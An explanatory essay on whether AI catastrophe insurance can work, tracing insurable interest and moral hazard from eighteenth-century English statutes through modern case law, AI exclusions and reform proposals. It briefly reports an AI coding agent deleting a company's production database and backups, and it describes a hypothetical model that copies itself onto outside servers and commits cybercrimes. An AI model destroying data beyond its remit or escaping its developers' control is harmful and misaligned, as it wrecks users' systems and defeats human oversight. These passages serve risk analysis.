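# Insurable interest and moral hazard in proposed insurance for AI catastrophes

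## What do insurable interest and moral hazard mean, and why do they matter for AI?

An insurer takes a fee and promises to pay if a particular loss happens. Since 2024, scholars, insurers and lawmakers have proposed insuring against disasters that AI systems might cause, partly to compensate victims and partly in the hope that insurers will push AI companies to be more careful. Whether that could work depends largely on two old ideas, insurable interest and moral hazard, which can both be explained using the example of a house fire.

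Suppose a house is worth $400,000, and its owner buys a policy that pays $400,000 if it burns down. If there is a fire, the payout roughly offsets her loss. Now suppose a stranger buys the same policy on the same house at the same price. The stranger loses nothing in a fire and collects $400,000. The policy protects the owner, but for the stranger it is a bet that creates a reason to burn the house down.

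A policyholder has an insurable interest in a person, thing or liability if they would suffer a loss when the insured event happens. An owner has this interest in their property. If a stranger with no such interest insures it, lawyers call the contract a wager policy. Eighteenth-century English statutes made this distinction binding, and it survives in modern codes. In New York, a property policy is enforceable only for the benefit of someone with an insurable interest, which the New York State Senate's *Insurable interest in property* defines to include any "lawful and substantial economic interest" in keeping the property safe.

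A related rule, the indemnity principle, limits an insurance payout to the loss the policyholder actually suffered. The insurable interest requirement alone would not stop an owner from insuring her $400,000 house for $1 million, because she has a real stake in the house, and she would gain $600,000 if it burned down.

Moral hazard occurs when insurance against a loss weakens the incentive to prevent it or creates an incentive to cause it. A policyholder may cause the loss to collect the payout, for example by burning down an insured building, or may simply take less care. A fully insured owner does not want a fire, but she has less reason to replace old wiring. Insurable interest and the indemnity principle discourage arson by removing the profit from it, but they do almost nothing about the wiring, because the careless owner clearly has an insurable interest in the building.

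Writers on AI insurance often treat moral hazard only as carelessness. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells cover for AI risks, defines it as the weaker incentive to take care when an insurer takes on the risk. Trout leaves out deliberate harm because the people who commit it cannot insure themselves against the consequences. This exclusion is reasonable for a developer's own liability policy, but it is less safe once other people can hold contracts that pay out on a disaster.

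### How a policy works

The price of a policy is its premium. A fair premium equals what the insurer expects to pay out, which is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. If one house in a thousand burns down each year, the fair premium for full cover on the $400,000 house is 0.001 × $400,000, or $400 a year. Real premiums are higher because the insurer must also pay staff and hold capital against bad years.

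Few policies cover everything. The retention (a "deductible" in household policies) is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears, and the limit is the most the policy will pay. With a $10,000 retention, the insurer's share of a total loss falls to $390,000 and the fair premium falls to $390. Business policies often have one limit for each claim and another for the whole policy period. Trout describes a company with a $5 million per-claim limit that suffers a data breach affecting 100,000 customers. If those customers file 50 lawsuits, the insurer still owes at most $5 million, because all 50 arise from one occurrence.

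The same terms determine how much care is worth taking. Suppose an alarm costs $120 a year and halves the chance of a fire. An owner without insurance would install it because it saves her $200 a year in expected losses. An owner with the policy above at a fixed premium wouldn't, because it saves her only $5, which is half of a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing her $10,000 retention. But if the insurer checks for alarms and halves the premium of anyone who has one, she saves another $195, so the alarm is worth buying. This is a risk-based premium, a price that rises and falls with the policyholder's risk. It works only if the insurer can tell whether there is an alarm.

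Insurers also face adverse selection, the tendency of people at higher risk to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose half of all owners face a one-in-a-thousand chance of fire and half face three in a thousand. A single fair price for full cover would be $800, but many of the safer owners, whose cover is worth about $400 to them, will drop out. The insurer is left with the riskier half and must charge $1,200.

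So far the policy has paid the owner for her own loss, which makes it first-party cover. Liability cover pays what the policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed, say if the fire spreads next door. One accident can call for both. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) works through the case of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental operators. According to its founder, in April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The lost data and revenue were PocketOS's own, a matter for first-party cover. Whatever it might owe its customers under their contracts would be a matter for liability cover. (The public record shows no insurance claim of either kind.)

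Trout expects moral hazard to be worse in liability insurance, which covers harm to other people. Even with generous fire insurance, homeowners have a reason to prevent fires, because they could be hurt themselves. That reason is missing when the harm falls on others.

An insurer can promise sums far larger than any one premium because it pools many policies. If it insures 100,000 houses that each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire in a given year, it should expect about 100 fires, and in most years the number will fall between 80 and 120. To guard against a worse year, it buys reinsurance from companies that pool the risks of many insurers. The estimate of 80 to 120 fires assumes that fires at different houses are largely independent. If a single wildfire could reach all 100,000, the average would be a poor guide to what the insurer might owe.

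### Why ordinary insurers are stepping back from AI

Until recently most American business policies did not mention AI at all, so insurers paid for AI-related losses under general wording. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". As Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, recounts, insurers are now ending the silence much as they did with hacking losses some twenty years ago, only faster. The main instrument comes from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts the standard forms on which most American general liability insurers build. (General liability is the basic business policy for claims of injury and property damage.) Since January 2026 those insurers have been able to add any of three optional exclusions:

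| Verisk form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations cover |

The exclusions are short and broadly worded. The narrowest form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses" and requires only that the injury arise out of such a system. Under the broadest form, a building contractor who used AI for one estimate on an otherwise ordinary job could lose cover for a later claim on that job, according to Matt Levin of the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, whom Rosanes (2026) interviewed for *The AI clause that may already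 be on your contractor client's policy*.

State insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The figure comes from an April report by the news outlet The Information and appears in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, of which 2,369 were already in force.

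These numbers are a better measure of how many insurers may use the exclusions than of how many do. A filing gives an insurer the right to use an exclusion, and some insurers want that right without any immediate plan to use it. AIG has said this is its position, according to CSIS. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions and concluded that the market is sorting AI risks by type. Some insurers now explicitly cover a model's declining performance, for example, or its false statements. The study relied on insurers' public descriptions, which Leung, Zhang and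 colleagues warn do not predict what a policy would pay on a claim.

The reasons for caution are clearer than the extent of the retreat. Insurers have long used nine criteria, which the actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982, to judge whether a private market can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI. They found that it fails three outright:

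- **Maximum possible loss.** Faulty or malicious AI-written code could disrupt services on a massive scale, and the losses could reach many policyholders at once. This is the wildfire problem. Thousands of unrelated companies may rely on the same model, so a pool of a thousand policies can behave like one very large policy.
- **Average loss amount.** An insurer cannot work out a fair premium without a typical size of loss. CSIS lists cases running from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion for which the AI company Anthropic settled a copyright suit.
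- **Information asymmetry.** Insurers struggle to verify how a business uses and controls its AI, so they can neither see neglect nor tell risky buyers from safe ones. Moral hazard and adverse selection both enter here.

Jia and colleagues call the ratings subjective and open to debate, and other insurers might well rate differently. In their survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses, the firms that used generative AI most, or had already suffered severe failures with it, wanted cover most. This suggests adverse selection but doesn't establish it, because a firm with more at stake would want more insurance even from an insurer that knew everything about it.

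### What an AI catastrophe is

Most of the losses in those cases, and nearly all of the controversy over exclusions, concern ordinary businesses that use AI. Insurers offered little cover for catastrophes even before the exclusions. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that their per-claim limits are low. He concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

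An AI catastrophe here means a rare, sudden loss caused by an AI system, of at least $100 million and possibly far more than any firm owns. The $100 million threshold comes from Trout, who also describes two hypothetical cases that differ in who gets hurt.

In the product case, one company uses another's AI coding agent, and the agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns and delays. The incident at PocketOS was similar but far smaller. The victims include the developer's customers, who chose the product, signed a contract for it and can take their business elsewhere afterwards.

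In the third-party case, a model still in testing copies itself onto outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought anything from the developer and may not have known the model existed. Because they cannot punish the developer by taking their business elsewhere, Trout expects the market to do less to keep it careful and sees more room for insurers to help.

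Neither kind of loss is well suited to pooling. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI incidents are becoming rarer per unit of use while the worst ones get larger. If the largest losses grow big enough, each new policy adds to an insurer's exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to pay for one, so selling more policies, the usual remedy, would make the insurer's position worse.

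Proposals for covering such losses range from ordinary liability policies to insurers that developers own jointly, bonds and government guarantees, and all of them raise the same three questions. The first is who may hold the cover. A developer has a stake because it might owe damages, and a customer has one because it might lose business, but an investor who simply collects when an AI disaster strikes looks much like the stranger with the fire policy. The second is whether cover makes a developer less careful, or whether a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm had little reason to be careful in the first place. The third is how an underwriter, the person who decides whom to insure and at what price, could check what happens inside an AI company well enough to charge careful developers less.

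## How did the law come to separate insurance from betting on other people's losses?

By the mid-eighteenth century, anyone in England could insure a ship as a bet that it would sink. Gamblers bought the same kind of marine policy as merchants, but with an added clause in which the insurer accepted the policy itself as conclusive proof of the holder's interest in the ship. The insurer gave up the right to ask whether the holder owned any part of it. Lawyers called these PPI terms, for "policy proof of interest".

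English judges were reluctant to override such clauses, according to *Insurance Contract Law* (2015), a survey by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. It is less clear whether they required an interest when a policy had no such clause. Loshin writes in *Insurance Law's Hapless Busybody* (2007) that the common law enforced insurance without an interest. The Law Commission found some early cases suggesting otherwise, including a 1743 decision that the holder of a fire policy needed an interest in the property both when the cover began and when the fire broke out.

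### Parliament acts on ships, then on lives

The Marine Insurance Act 1745, which received royal assent only in August 1746, voided any policy on a British ship or its cargo made "interest or no interest", on PPI terms, or by way of wagering. Its preamble lists the harms that policies without interest had caused. People had "fraudulently lost" great numbers of ships, with their cargoes, to collect the insurance. Smugglers had used the policies to protect themselves against loss while hiding what they were doing, and a practice meant to encourage trade had become a form of gambling.

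For almost thirty years after that, people could still bet on lives by taking out policies on George II, former prime minister Sir Robert Walpole, and distant relatives and acquaintances. Newspapers printed the odds of public figures surviving, and many people believed that reading the odds hastened the deaths of those named. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Insurable Interest* (2008) also describes the case of Admiral Byng, whom a court martial condemned to death after a British defeat at Minorca in 1756. The court recommended mercy, but the king ignored it, and a firing squad shot Byng in 1757. Those who had insured his life then claimed on their policies.

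In the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, Parliament called insurance taken out without an interest in the insured event "a mischievous kind of gaming". The first of the Act's four sections voids any insurance on a life, or on "any other event or events whatsoever", for the benefit of someone who has no interest in it. The second requires the policy to name the people who do have an interest. The third limits the payout to the value of that interest, so a creditor owed £100 cannot collect £1,000 on the debtor's death. The fourth exempts insurance on ships, goods and merchandise.

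In *Kent v Bird* (1777), Lord Mansfield, the chief justice who shaped much of English commercial law, described an insurance policy as by nature "a contract of indemnity, and of great benefit to trade", which gamblers had "perverted" by turning it into a wager (quoted in Davey, 2004, *The reform of gambling and the future of insurance law*). He objected to the misuse of insurance, since English courts at the time did not refuse to enforce a bet merely because it was a bet. When he threw out wagers on the sex of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat, in 1778, he did so because the case was indecent and did a gross injury to a third person.

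Attitudes to gambling hardened in the nineteenth century, and the Gaming Act 1845 made all wagers unenforceable. As a side effect, the Act covered fire policies bought by people with no interest in the building, because those policies were wagers. Neither of the earlier insurance Acts clearly covered them. Parliament restated the marine rules in the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and three years later made marine wagering a crime punishable by up to six months in prison. The Law Commission found no evidence that anyone had ever been prosecuted for it.

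### What counts as an interest

None of the eighteenth-century Acts defined insurable interest, so judges had to. They still start from *Lucena v Craufurd* (1806). The king had appointed commissioners to oversee a venture to bring ships into British ports. The ships were lost on the voyage, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, had to decide whether the commissioners had enough interest in them to insure them.

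The Lords asked other judges for advice, and one of them, Mr Justice Lawrence, proposed a broad test, now called the factual-expectation test. He said that to be interested in a thing is to have "benefit from its existence, prejudice from its destruction". The loss did not have to follow from a legal right, as long as it would follow in the ordinary and probable course of things. But Lawrence wanted something close to certainty, and would not have let anyone insure a speculative profit.

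Lord Eldon, who gave the leading opinion, required more than that. Under his legal-right test, the policyholder had to hold either a legal stake in the property itself or "a right derivable out of some contract" concerning it. Eldon said he had tried and failed to find a category between a certainty and an expectation.

Suppose a café gets nearly all its customers from the theatre next door. Its owner has a good case for an insurable interest in the theatre under Lawrence's test, because she will almost certainly lose money if it burns down. She has no insurable interest under Eldon's test, since she has no right in the theatre. Eldon's test is easier for a court to apply, because it can look for a title or a contract, but Lawrence's test comes closer to identifying who would want the theatre not to burn.

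*Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925) shows that someone can stand to lose from damage to property without having an insurable interest in it. Macaura was the only shareholder of a timber company and its main creditor. He insured the company's timber in his own name, and a fire destroyed it. The House of Lords held that the insurers owed him nothing because the timber belonged to the company. As Lord Sumner put it in a passage reprinted in Legal Guide's *Insurance Principles I*, "It was not his." Macaura had no security over the timber either. Yet as sole shareholder and main creditor he would bear most of the loss, which is what the insurable interest requirement is supposed to ensure.

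A shareholder had won a similar case about sixty years earlier. In *Wilson v Jones*, Wilson took out a policy connected with a telegraph cable that his company was laying. The policy was on a standard form, with a handwritten addition covering every risk "attending the conveyance and successful laying of the cable". The court read this as insurance on Wilson's own stake in the project's success, and the insurer had to pay. The Law Commission says he had insured the right thing in the right capacity. Macaura might also have won if he had insured the value of his shares.

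The Supreme Court of Canada went further and dropped the legal-right test in *Kosmopoulos et al. v. Constitution Insurance Co. of Canada et al* (1987). A man had incorporated his leather goods business and was its sole shareholder, but he went on running it himself, and the lease and the insurance policy stayed in his name. After a fire damaged the company's assets, the insurers argued, as in *Macaura*, that he had no interest in them.

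The court rejected two easy ways to rule for him. It would not "lift the corporate veil" and treat the company's property as his, and it would not treat him as a custodian of the goods, since he held them only as the company's director and employee. Instead, it applied Lawrence's test from 181 years earlier and held that a sole shareholder has an insurable interest in the company's assets because he has a "moral certainty of advantage or benefit" from them. To reach this result, the court declined to follow two of its own decisions, from 1966 and 1970.

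English courts have moved in the same direction without openly abandoning Eldon. The Law Commission says they have "inched towards" factual expectation, especially where the insurer knew the policyholder's circumstances and wrote the policy to fit them. One reason is that the objection that a policyholder has no insurable interest nearly always comes from an insurer trying to avoid a claim. In 1884 the senior judge Brett said that courts should always "lean in favour of an insurable interest" if the facts and the law allowed it, because an insurer who has taken the premium has little moral claim to the defence.

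The Marine Insurance Act 1906 is the only British statute that attempts to define insurable interest, and it applies only to marine insurance. A person has an interest if they stand in a legal or equitable relation to the voyage or the property at risk, and because of it could benefit from safe arrival, suffer from a loss, or become liable for one. ("Equitable" refers to rights that the old courts of equity recognised, such as those of a beneficiary under a trust.) Possible liability is enough, so a carrier can have an interest in cargo that belongs to somebody else.

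### Lives, and the timing of the interest

For life insurance, the English courts kept a much narrower rule. People may insure their own lives and those of their husbands or wives for any amount, because the law presumes affection. To insure almost anyone else's life, they must show that the death would cause them a financial loss the law recognises, which generally means a loss of money that somebody had a legal duty to pay. In *Harse v Pearl Life* (1904), a son had insured the life of his mother, who kept house for him, and said the money was for her funeral. The court held the policy void because he had no legal duty to bury her and she had no legal duty to keep house.

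*Hebdon v West* (1863) applied the same rule to the amount. A clerk had insured his employer's life under two policies, for £5,000 and £2,500. He had a seven-year contract at £600 a year, worth £4,200, and owed his employer £4,700, which the employer had promised not to call in during his own lifetime. Together these came to £8,900, more than the two policies combined. The court counted only the contract, because the promise about the loan was not legally binding. The first insurer had already paid £5,000, more than the contract was worth, so the clerk got nothing from the second.

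Marine and life insurance differ on when the interest must exist. Under the 1906 Act, the buyer of a marine policy must have an interest at the time of the loss but need not have one earlier, provided they expected to acquire it. This suits merchants, who may insure a cargo before they own it. For life insurance, the courts settled on the opposite rule in *Dalby v India and London Life* (1854). The policyholder needs an interest when taking out the policy but not when the insured person dies.

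Courts test whether a life policy is a wager only when it is taken out, which makes sense if life insurance is not a contract of indemnity. An English court had treated it as one in 1807, which implied that a creditor whose debtor had since repaid the loan had lost nothing and could claim nothing. After *Dalby*, a creditor who lends £10,000 and insures the borrower's life for that sum can keep paying the premiums after the loan is repaid and still collect when the borrower dies. A divorced wife can also keep a policy on her former husband. Both would then gain from the death without losing anything by it.

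The Law Commission's account of the position can be reduced to three rows:

| Insurance | What the policyholder must show | When |
|---|---|---|
| Marine | A legal or equitable relation to the voyage or property, through which a loss would hurt them or make them liable (other interests may also count) | At the time of the loss |
| Life | Their own life or a spouse's, or a financial loss the law recognises | When taking out the policy |
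| Fire and other non-marine indemnity cover | Usually a right in the property or under a contract, though a likely loss can be enough | In England unclear, but probably at the time of the loss; in Scotland, when taking out the policy |

Some policies combine features of more than one row. *Feasey v Sun Life Assurance Company of Canada and another* (Court of Appeal, 2003) concerned Steamship Mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which covered shipowners against claims for deaths and injuries on board. Steamship bought a policy from a syndicate at Lloyd's of London that paid a fixed sum for each death or disablement, rather than reimbursing what Steamship paid out, as ordinary reinsurance would have done. The policy was written this way because Lloyd's rules required smaller reserves for fixed-sum policies. The parties set the sums to roughly match what Steamship would owe across the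 whole portfolio, though not on any single claim.

In January 2000 the companies that had reinsured the syndicate stopped paying. One of them, Sun Life, argued that the policy was insurance on lives in which Steamship had no interest, and was therefore illegal under the 1774 Act. Two of the three judges disagreed, because Steamship would have to pay when these people died or were hurt, and the purpose of the policy was to cover that liability. Lord Justice Ward reluctantly dissented. He thought *Lucena* and *Macaura* required a legal or equitable relation to the thing insured, and that only Parliament or the House of Lords could relax that requirement for commercial convenience. Under this decision, the holder of a policy that pays a fixed sum can still have an insurable interest if the policy covers a real liability, at least when it insures many lives over a long period.

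### The rule crosses the Atlantic

American courts adopted the rule without the English statutes. According to Loshin, the earliest reported American decision on it is a Massachusetts case of 1815. Nancy Lord had no property, and her brother Jabez had supported and educated her for years. Before he sailed from Boston for South America, she had a seven-month, $5,000 policy on his life, at a premium of 1%, or $50, a month. He died and the underwriters refused to pay, arguing that a sister had no interest the law could recognise, because her brother could have stopped supporting her at any time.

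In *Lord v. Dall*, Chief Justice Parker agreed that the sister needed an insurable interest in her brother's life, because without one the contract would be "a mere wager-policy" and void as contrary to the general policy of the law. But he found that she had one. He reasoned that children could insure a father who supported them, even though a father, beyond a basic duty to keep them off public charity, was as free to withdraw his support as a brother was. The Massachusetts court accepted the sister's dependence in fact, whereas an English court would have looked for a legal duty to support her.

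The harder question for American courts was whether someone who could not buy a policy on a stranger's life could take one over from that stranger. In February 1872 Henry Crosser, a 27-year-old tanner in Kentucky, applied for $5,000 of insurance on his own life. The same day he signed an agreement with the Scioto Trust Association, an Ohio partnership, which would pay all the premiums and take nine-tenths of the money when he died. Crosser paid the association a $6 fee and annual dues of $2.50. He died nineteen months later. The association collected the $5,000 and gave his widow $500, less the fees he owed, and the administrator of his estate sued for the rest.

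The U.S. Supreme Court decided for the estate in *Warnock v. Davis* (1881). Justice Field defined an insurable interest as a relationship of money, blood or marriage that justifies a reasonable expectation of benefit from the person staying alive. Without one, he wrote, the holder is "directly interested in the early death of the assured", and such policies tend "to create a desire for the event". Field thought it made no difference whether the association had bought the policy itself or taken it over from Crosser, since it had the same reason to want him dead. The association could keep what it had spent on premiums, with interest, but had to give the rest to the estate.

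Thirty years later the same court reached the opposite result in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911). John Burchard had paid two premiums on a policy on his own life and was behind on the third. He needed money for an operation, so he sold the policy to a Dr Grigsby for $100 and a promise to pay the later premiums. When Burchard died, his estate argued that Grigsby should get back only what he had paid, as the association had in *Warnock*. The court awarded Grigsby the full payout.

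Justice Holmes, writing for the court, began by explaining that the rule exists because a policy on a stranger's life gives its holder "a sinister counter-interest in having the life come to an end". He admitted that some such interest always exists, even in a family. The insurable interest requirement lowers the risk by ensuring that the holder also has a reason to want the person alive, and by limiting holders to a group less likely than "criminals at large" to kill that person.

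Neither safeguard applied to Grigsby, who had no interest in Burchard's life. Holmes answered that Burchard had chosen him, and that letting a man sell his own valid policy to someone he "is not afraid to trust" is very different from letting anybody insure anybody. He added that life insurance had become a common form of saving, and that an owner who could sell only to relatives and creditors would get a poor price. Holmes distinguished *Warnock* as a case in which the policy had been a wager from the start, with Crosser's name used to disguise it.

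The two decisions' outcomes are compatible because their facts differ, but their reasoning conflicts. Field looked at what the holder stood to gain, and by that test Grigsby was as dangerous as the Scioto Trust Association. Holmes looked at how the policy began and whether the person at risk had agreed to the transfer. Holmes's approach prevailed, so the American rule, like the English one after *Dalby*, came to depend mainly on how a policy starts.

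### From gambling to moral hazard

Holmes also remarked that the old English objection to these policies was that they were gambling, not that they tempted anyone to murder. His own opinion helped complete the shift from the first objection to the second, which Loshin traces through the American cases. In 1881 Field still called the contract a wager, but the harm he described was a motive to want someone dead, and by 1911 that motive was the main objection. Moral hazard has been the usual justification for requiring an insurable interest ever since.

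Loshin offers a logical reason for the change. Every insurance contract is a kind of bet, since money changes hands depending on an uncertain event. Defining a wager as a policy without an insurable interest restates the rule without giving a reason to forbid such policies. Once gambling no longer seemed a sufficient reason, the best remaining reason was the harm to the person or property insured.

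The legal scholar Roy Kreitner gave a social explanation in a 2000 article, which Loshin summarises. Insurance was once a suspect business, and its association with gambling threatened to discredit it. The insurable interest requirement let the industry's defenders distinguish real insurance from gambling. As the public came to see insurance as respectable saving, and to tolerate financial speculation more generally, the industry no longer needed the distinction to protect its reputation. Everyone was by then willing to admit that a transaction was gambling, and the question became how to regulate it.

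Kreitner's account explains well why the language of wagering faded, particularly in life insurance, where the 1774 Act mentions only gaming. It fits shipping less well, because the preamble of the 1745 Act begins with the sunken ships and mentions gambling last, and the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe that Act's aim as preventing moral hazard. Gambling and moral hazard were therefore both concerns from the start, and over the next 150 years courts changed which one they relied on.

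Whether the rule is meant to prevent gambling or moral hazard affects whom it should stop. A rule against gambling should stop any stranger from betting on a shipwreck, whether or not they are aboard, while a rule against moral hazard should mainly stop people who could sink the ship. The legal test does not consider whether the policyholder has an opportunity to cause the loss, a point its critics have emphasized.

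### Britain after the Gambling Act 2005

In Britain, the Gambling Act 2005 unintentionally broke the old link between gambling and insurance law. The Act set up a system of licensed gambling and let customers sue bookmakers for their winnings by repealing the section of the 1845 Act that made wagers unenforceable. Since September 2007, a contract's connection with gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement".

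That repealed section was also the main statutory basis for requiring an insurable interest in fire, theft and other non-marine indemnity insurance. Parliament repealed it without discussing this. In their 2008 paper, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission tentatively concluded that the requirement had disappeared for such insurance in England, "more by accident than design", but survived in Scotland, where it comes from the common law. In *Insurable Interest*, Nicoll (2008) called the result surprising because nobody had debated its ramifications.

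Several respondents to the Commissions disagreed. The Lloyd's Market Association pointed out that the 2005 Act defines gambling, betting and gaming without mentioning insurance, and called its effect on insurance theoretical at best. The barrister Mark Templeman argued that a policy without insurable interest is void for reasons of public policy that go beyond gambling, so it remains void even though gambling contracts are now enforceable. Another barrister, Nicholas Legh-Jones, doubted that the 1845 Act had ever been the source of the full requirement. He noted that a buyer with a genuine expectation of loss was not gambling, yet could still fail the courts' test of interest. The Law Commission now says that a common-law requirement probably exists in England but that the point "is by no means certain".

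The uncertainty about insurable interest has little practical effect on ordinary policies, because under the indemnity principle they pay only for the policyholder's own loss, and a stranger has none. The principle offers no such protection when a policy pays a set amount regardless of loss, such as £100,000 if a certain building burns down. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found the law on these policies particularly unclear and observed that, without a requirement of interest, they would resemble credit derivatives.

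The two Commissions have been trying to reform this law since 2006. In 2008 they proposed abolishing the requirement for indemnity insurance, on the ground that the indemnity principle already made it unnecessary, and keeping a wider version for life insurance. After objections, they proposed instead to confirm the requirement for all insurance. In April 2016 they published a draft Bill covering both life and non-life policies. In *Insurable interest*, the consultation on that draft, the Law Commission said it hoped the Bill would be suitable for a special parliamentary procedure for uncontroversial bills.

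The first draft Bill drew 23 responses, and hardly any respondents wanted new legislation on non-life insurance. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Reforming insurance contract law* (2018) therefore presented a second draft, limited to insurance on people's lives and health. Anyone with a "reasonable prospect" of economic loss from a person's death, injury or illness could insure against it, even without a legal right. Cohabitants, children and grandchildren would join spouses among the people one may insure automatically. A policy without interest would be void but no longer illegal, so an honest buyer could usually recover the premiums. The Bill would also repeal the unused criminal offence of 1909 but otherwise leave marine insurance unchanged.

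Parents and grandparents are not on the automatic list. Some of those consulted wanted them included, partly so that families could insure against the cost of care. The Commissions refused because of moral hazard, comparing the vulnerability of older people with the concerns raised in debates about assisted dying. Under the draft, a son in Harse's position could insure his mother if he could show that he was likely to lose money if she died, but not merely because he was her son.

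The consultation on the second draft closed in October 2018. In August 2026, according to the project page for the Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law*, the Commission was still analysing the responses and had not published its final recommendations. Parliament has enacted neither draft. The Acts of 1774 and 1906 still govern life and marine insurance. For most other insurance in England, the requirement of an insurable interest rests on a common-law rule that the courts have not clearly confirmed.

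## Does requiring an insurable interest work, and which contracts escape it?

In most of the English cases above, the insurer that had sold the policy was the one objecting that the policyholder had no insurable interest. This pattern matters to Loshin's main argument that the requirement encourages the policies it exists to prevent.

### Why an insurer might sell a policy it could later void

Insurable interest is a matter of degree, but courts have to give a yes-or-no answer. American courts disagree about whether affection alone gives someone an insurable interest in a brother's life, and about whether a business partner's interest survives the end of the partnership. An insurer can therefore sell many policies in good faith without knowing whether a court would enforce them.

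Loshin uses an example to show how this uncertainty helps the insurer. A policy pays $100 if an event with a 20% chance happens, so it costs the insurer $20 on average. If there is a 50% chance that a court would void the policy for lack of insurable interest, the average cost falls to $10.

Suppose the insurer charges $20, the fair price of an enforceable policy. If it can keep the premium when a court voids the policy, it makes $10 on average. American courts disagree about whether it can. In Alabama, according to Bradley (2017), the insurer must repay the premiums on a void policy, but without interest. In England it need not repay them, because a policy without an insurable interest is illegal as well as void. An insurer that must give refunds still profits, because it owes them only when a claim arises and a court voids the policy. This happens 10% of the time, so refunds cost $2 on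 average and leave a profit of $8.

Now suppose the policy gives its buyer such a strong motive that the chance of the event doubles to 40%. An insurer certain to pay would lose $20 on average and should turn this buyer away. An insurer with a 50% chance of not having to pay the claim, and no duty to refund the premium, would break even. The insurer has less reason to refuse dangerous buyers because a court may excuse it from paying.

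Loshin describes an "insurable interest two-step", in which the insurer asks few questions when it sells the policy and objects that the buyer had no insurable interest only after a loss. This works only when the policy's validity is in doubt, because an insurer that knowingly sells a plainly void policy risks a claim for bad faith, and one that sells a plainly valid policy has to pay. Buyers who don't expect the objection may also save less, because they are relying on cover they don't have.

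The legal scholar Robert Merkin wrote in 1980 that an English insurer has no legal duty to check whether its policies are valid and benefits from the premiums if it doesn't check (quoted in Davey, *Insurable Interest as Insurance Regulation*).

### Abolishing the rule, and the replies

Loshin considers three ways to fix the doctrine. Clearer rules would help, but generations of lawyers have asked for them without success, and a strict rule would void more harmless policies. Holding insurers liable for selling bad policies would work least well in doubtful cases, where the insurer could argue that it reasonably believed the policy was valid. The third option, adopted in Texas, lets the dead person's estate claim the payout. This removes the insurer's gain, but it can take the money from an innocent policyholder who didn't know the law.

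Loshin therefore suggests abolishing the requirement. An insurer that had to pay every claim would either charge dangerous buyers more or refuse them. Insurers already take such precautions without instruction from judges. Many life policies exclude suicide during the first two years, and many fire insurers charge less for homes with smoke alarms. Loshin thinks insurers are better than courts at estimating risk, and that they have not looked for better warning signs than insurable interest because the doctrine protects them from the consequences of not doing so.

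In a footnote, Loshin considers an objection to his own argument: perfectly competitive insurers would have to pass their gain on to buyers through lower premiums, and so would no longer profit from doubtful policies. He replies that insurance markets are far from perfectly competitive, and that even under perfect competition the doctrine would only stop encouraging dangerous policies, not discourage them.

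A more serious difficulty is that when a policy leads to murder, the insurer loses only the payout, while the victim loses their life. If one in every 100,000 policies of $500 leads to a murder, murder costs the insurer half a cent per policy, so it would not spend even a dollar per policy on checks. Higher premiums would not solve this either, because the insurer cannot charge would-be murderers more without knowing who they are.

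Scholars disagree about whether the doctrine is useful. Gary Meggitt believes it serves no practical or legal purpose, according to HKU Law's *Gary Meggitt on the Doctrine of Insurable Interest* (2015), and Atmeh (2011) also argued against it in *Regulation Not Prohibition*. According to Routledge, a later book by Franziska Arnold-Dwyer argues that the traditional reasons for the rule are far from obsolete, and British insurers overwhelmingly want to keep it. The insurers' support is weak evidence that the rule protects the public because, on Loshin's account, they benefit from being able to void policies.

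Legislators can also keep the requirement but change what happens when a policy fails it. Wisconsin has done this by statute, according to the National Law Review's *Sun Life Assurance v. U.S. Bank*. An insurer there refused to pay a bank that held a policy on a stranger's life, and the courts made the insurer pay the death benefit, interest and damages for bad faith. This approach removes the insurer's reward for selling carelessly, but it also lets a stranger profit from the death.

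### The murder of Shirley Weldon

In 1952 Earle Dennison, an Alabama nurse, killed her late husband's two-year-old niece, Shirley Weldon, by putting arsenic in the child's drinks. Dennison had taken out three policies on Shirley's life, worth $6,500 in total. While Shirley was dying in the hospital where Dennison worked, Dennison drove about twelve miles to pay the premium on a policy that was about to lapse. Alabama executed her for the murder.

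Shirley's father sued the three insurers. They had checked very little, according to the Supreme Court of Alabama's opinion in *Liberty National Life Insurance Company v. Weldon* (1957). One company's agent took the application from a woman he had never met, and a doctor signed the medical certificate without seeing the child. The father testified that he had told another company's agent he didn't want anyone insuring his children, but that company still issued its policy. Neither parent knew about any of the policies.

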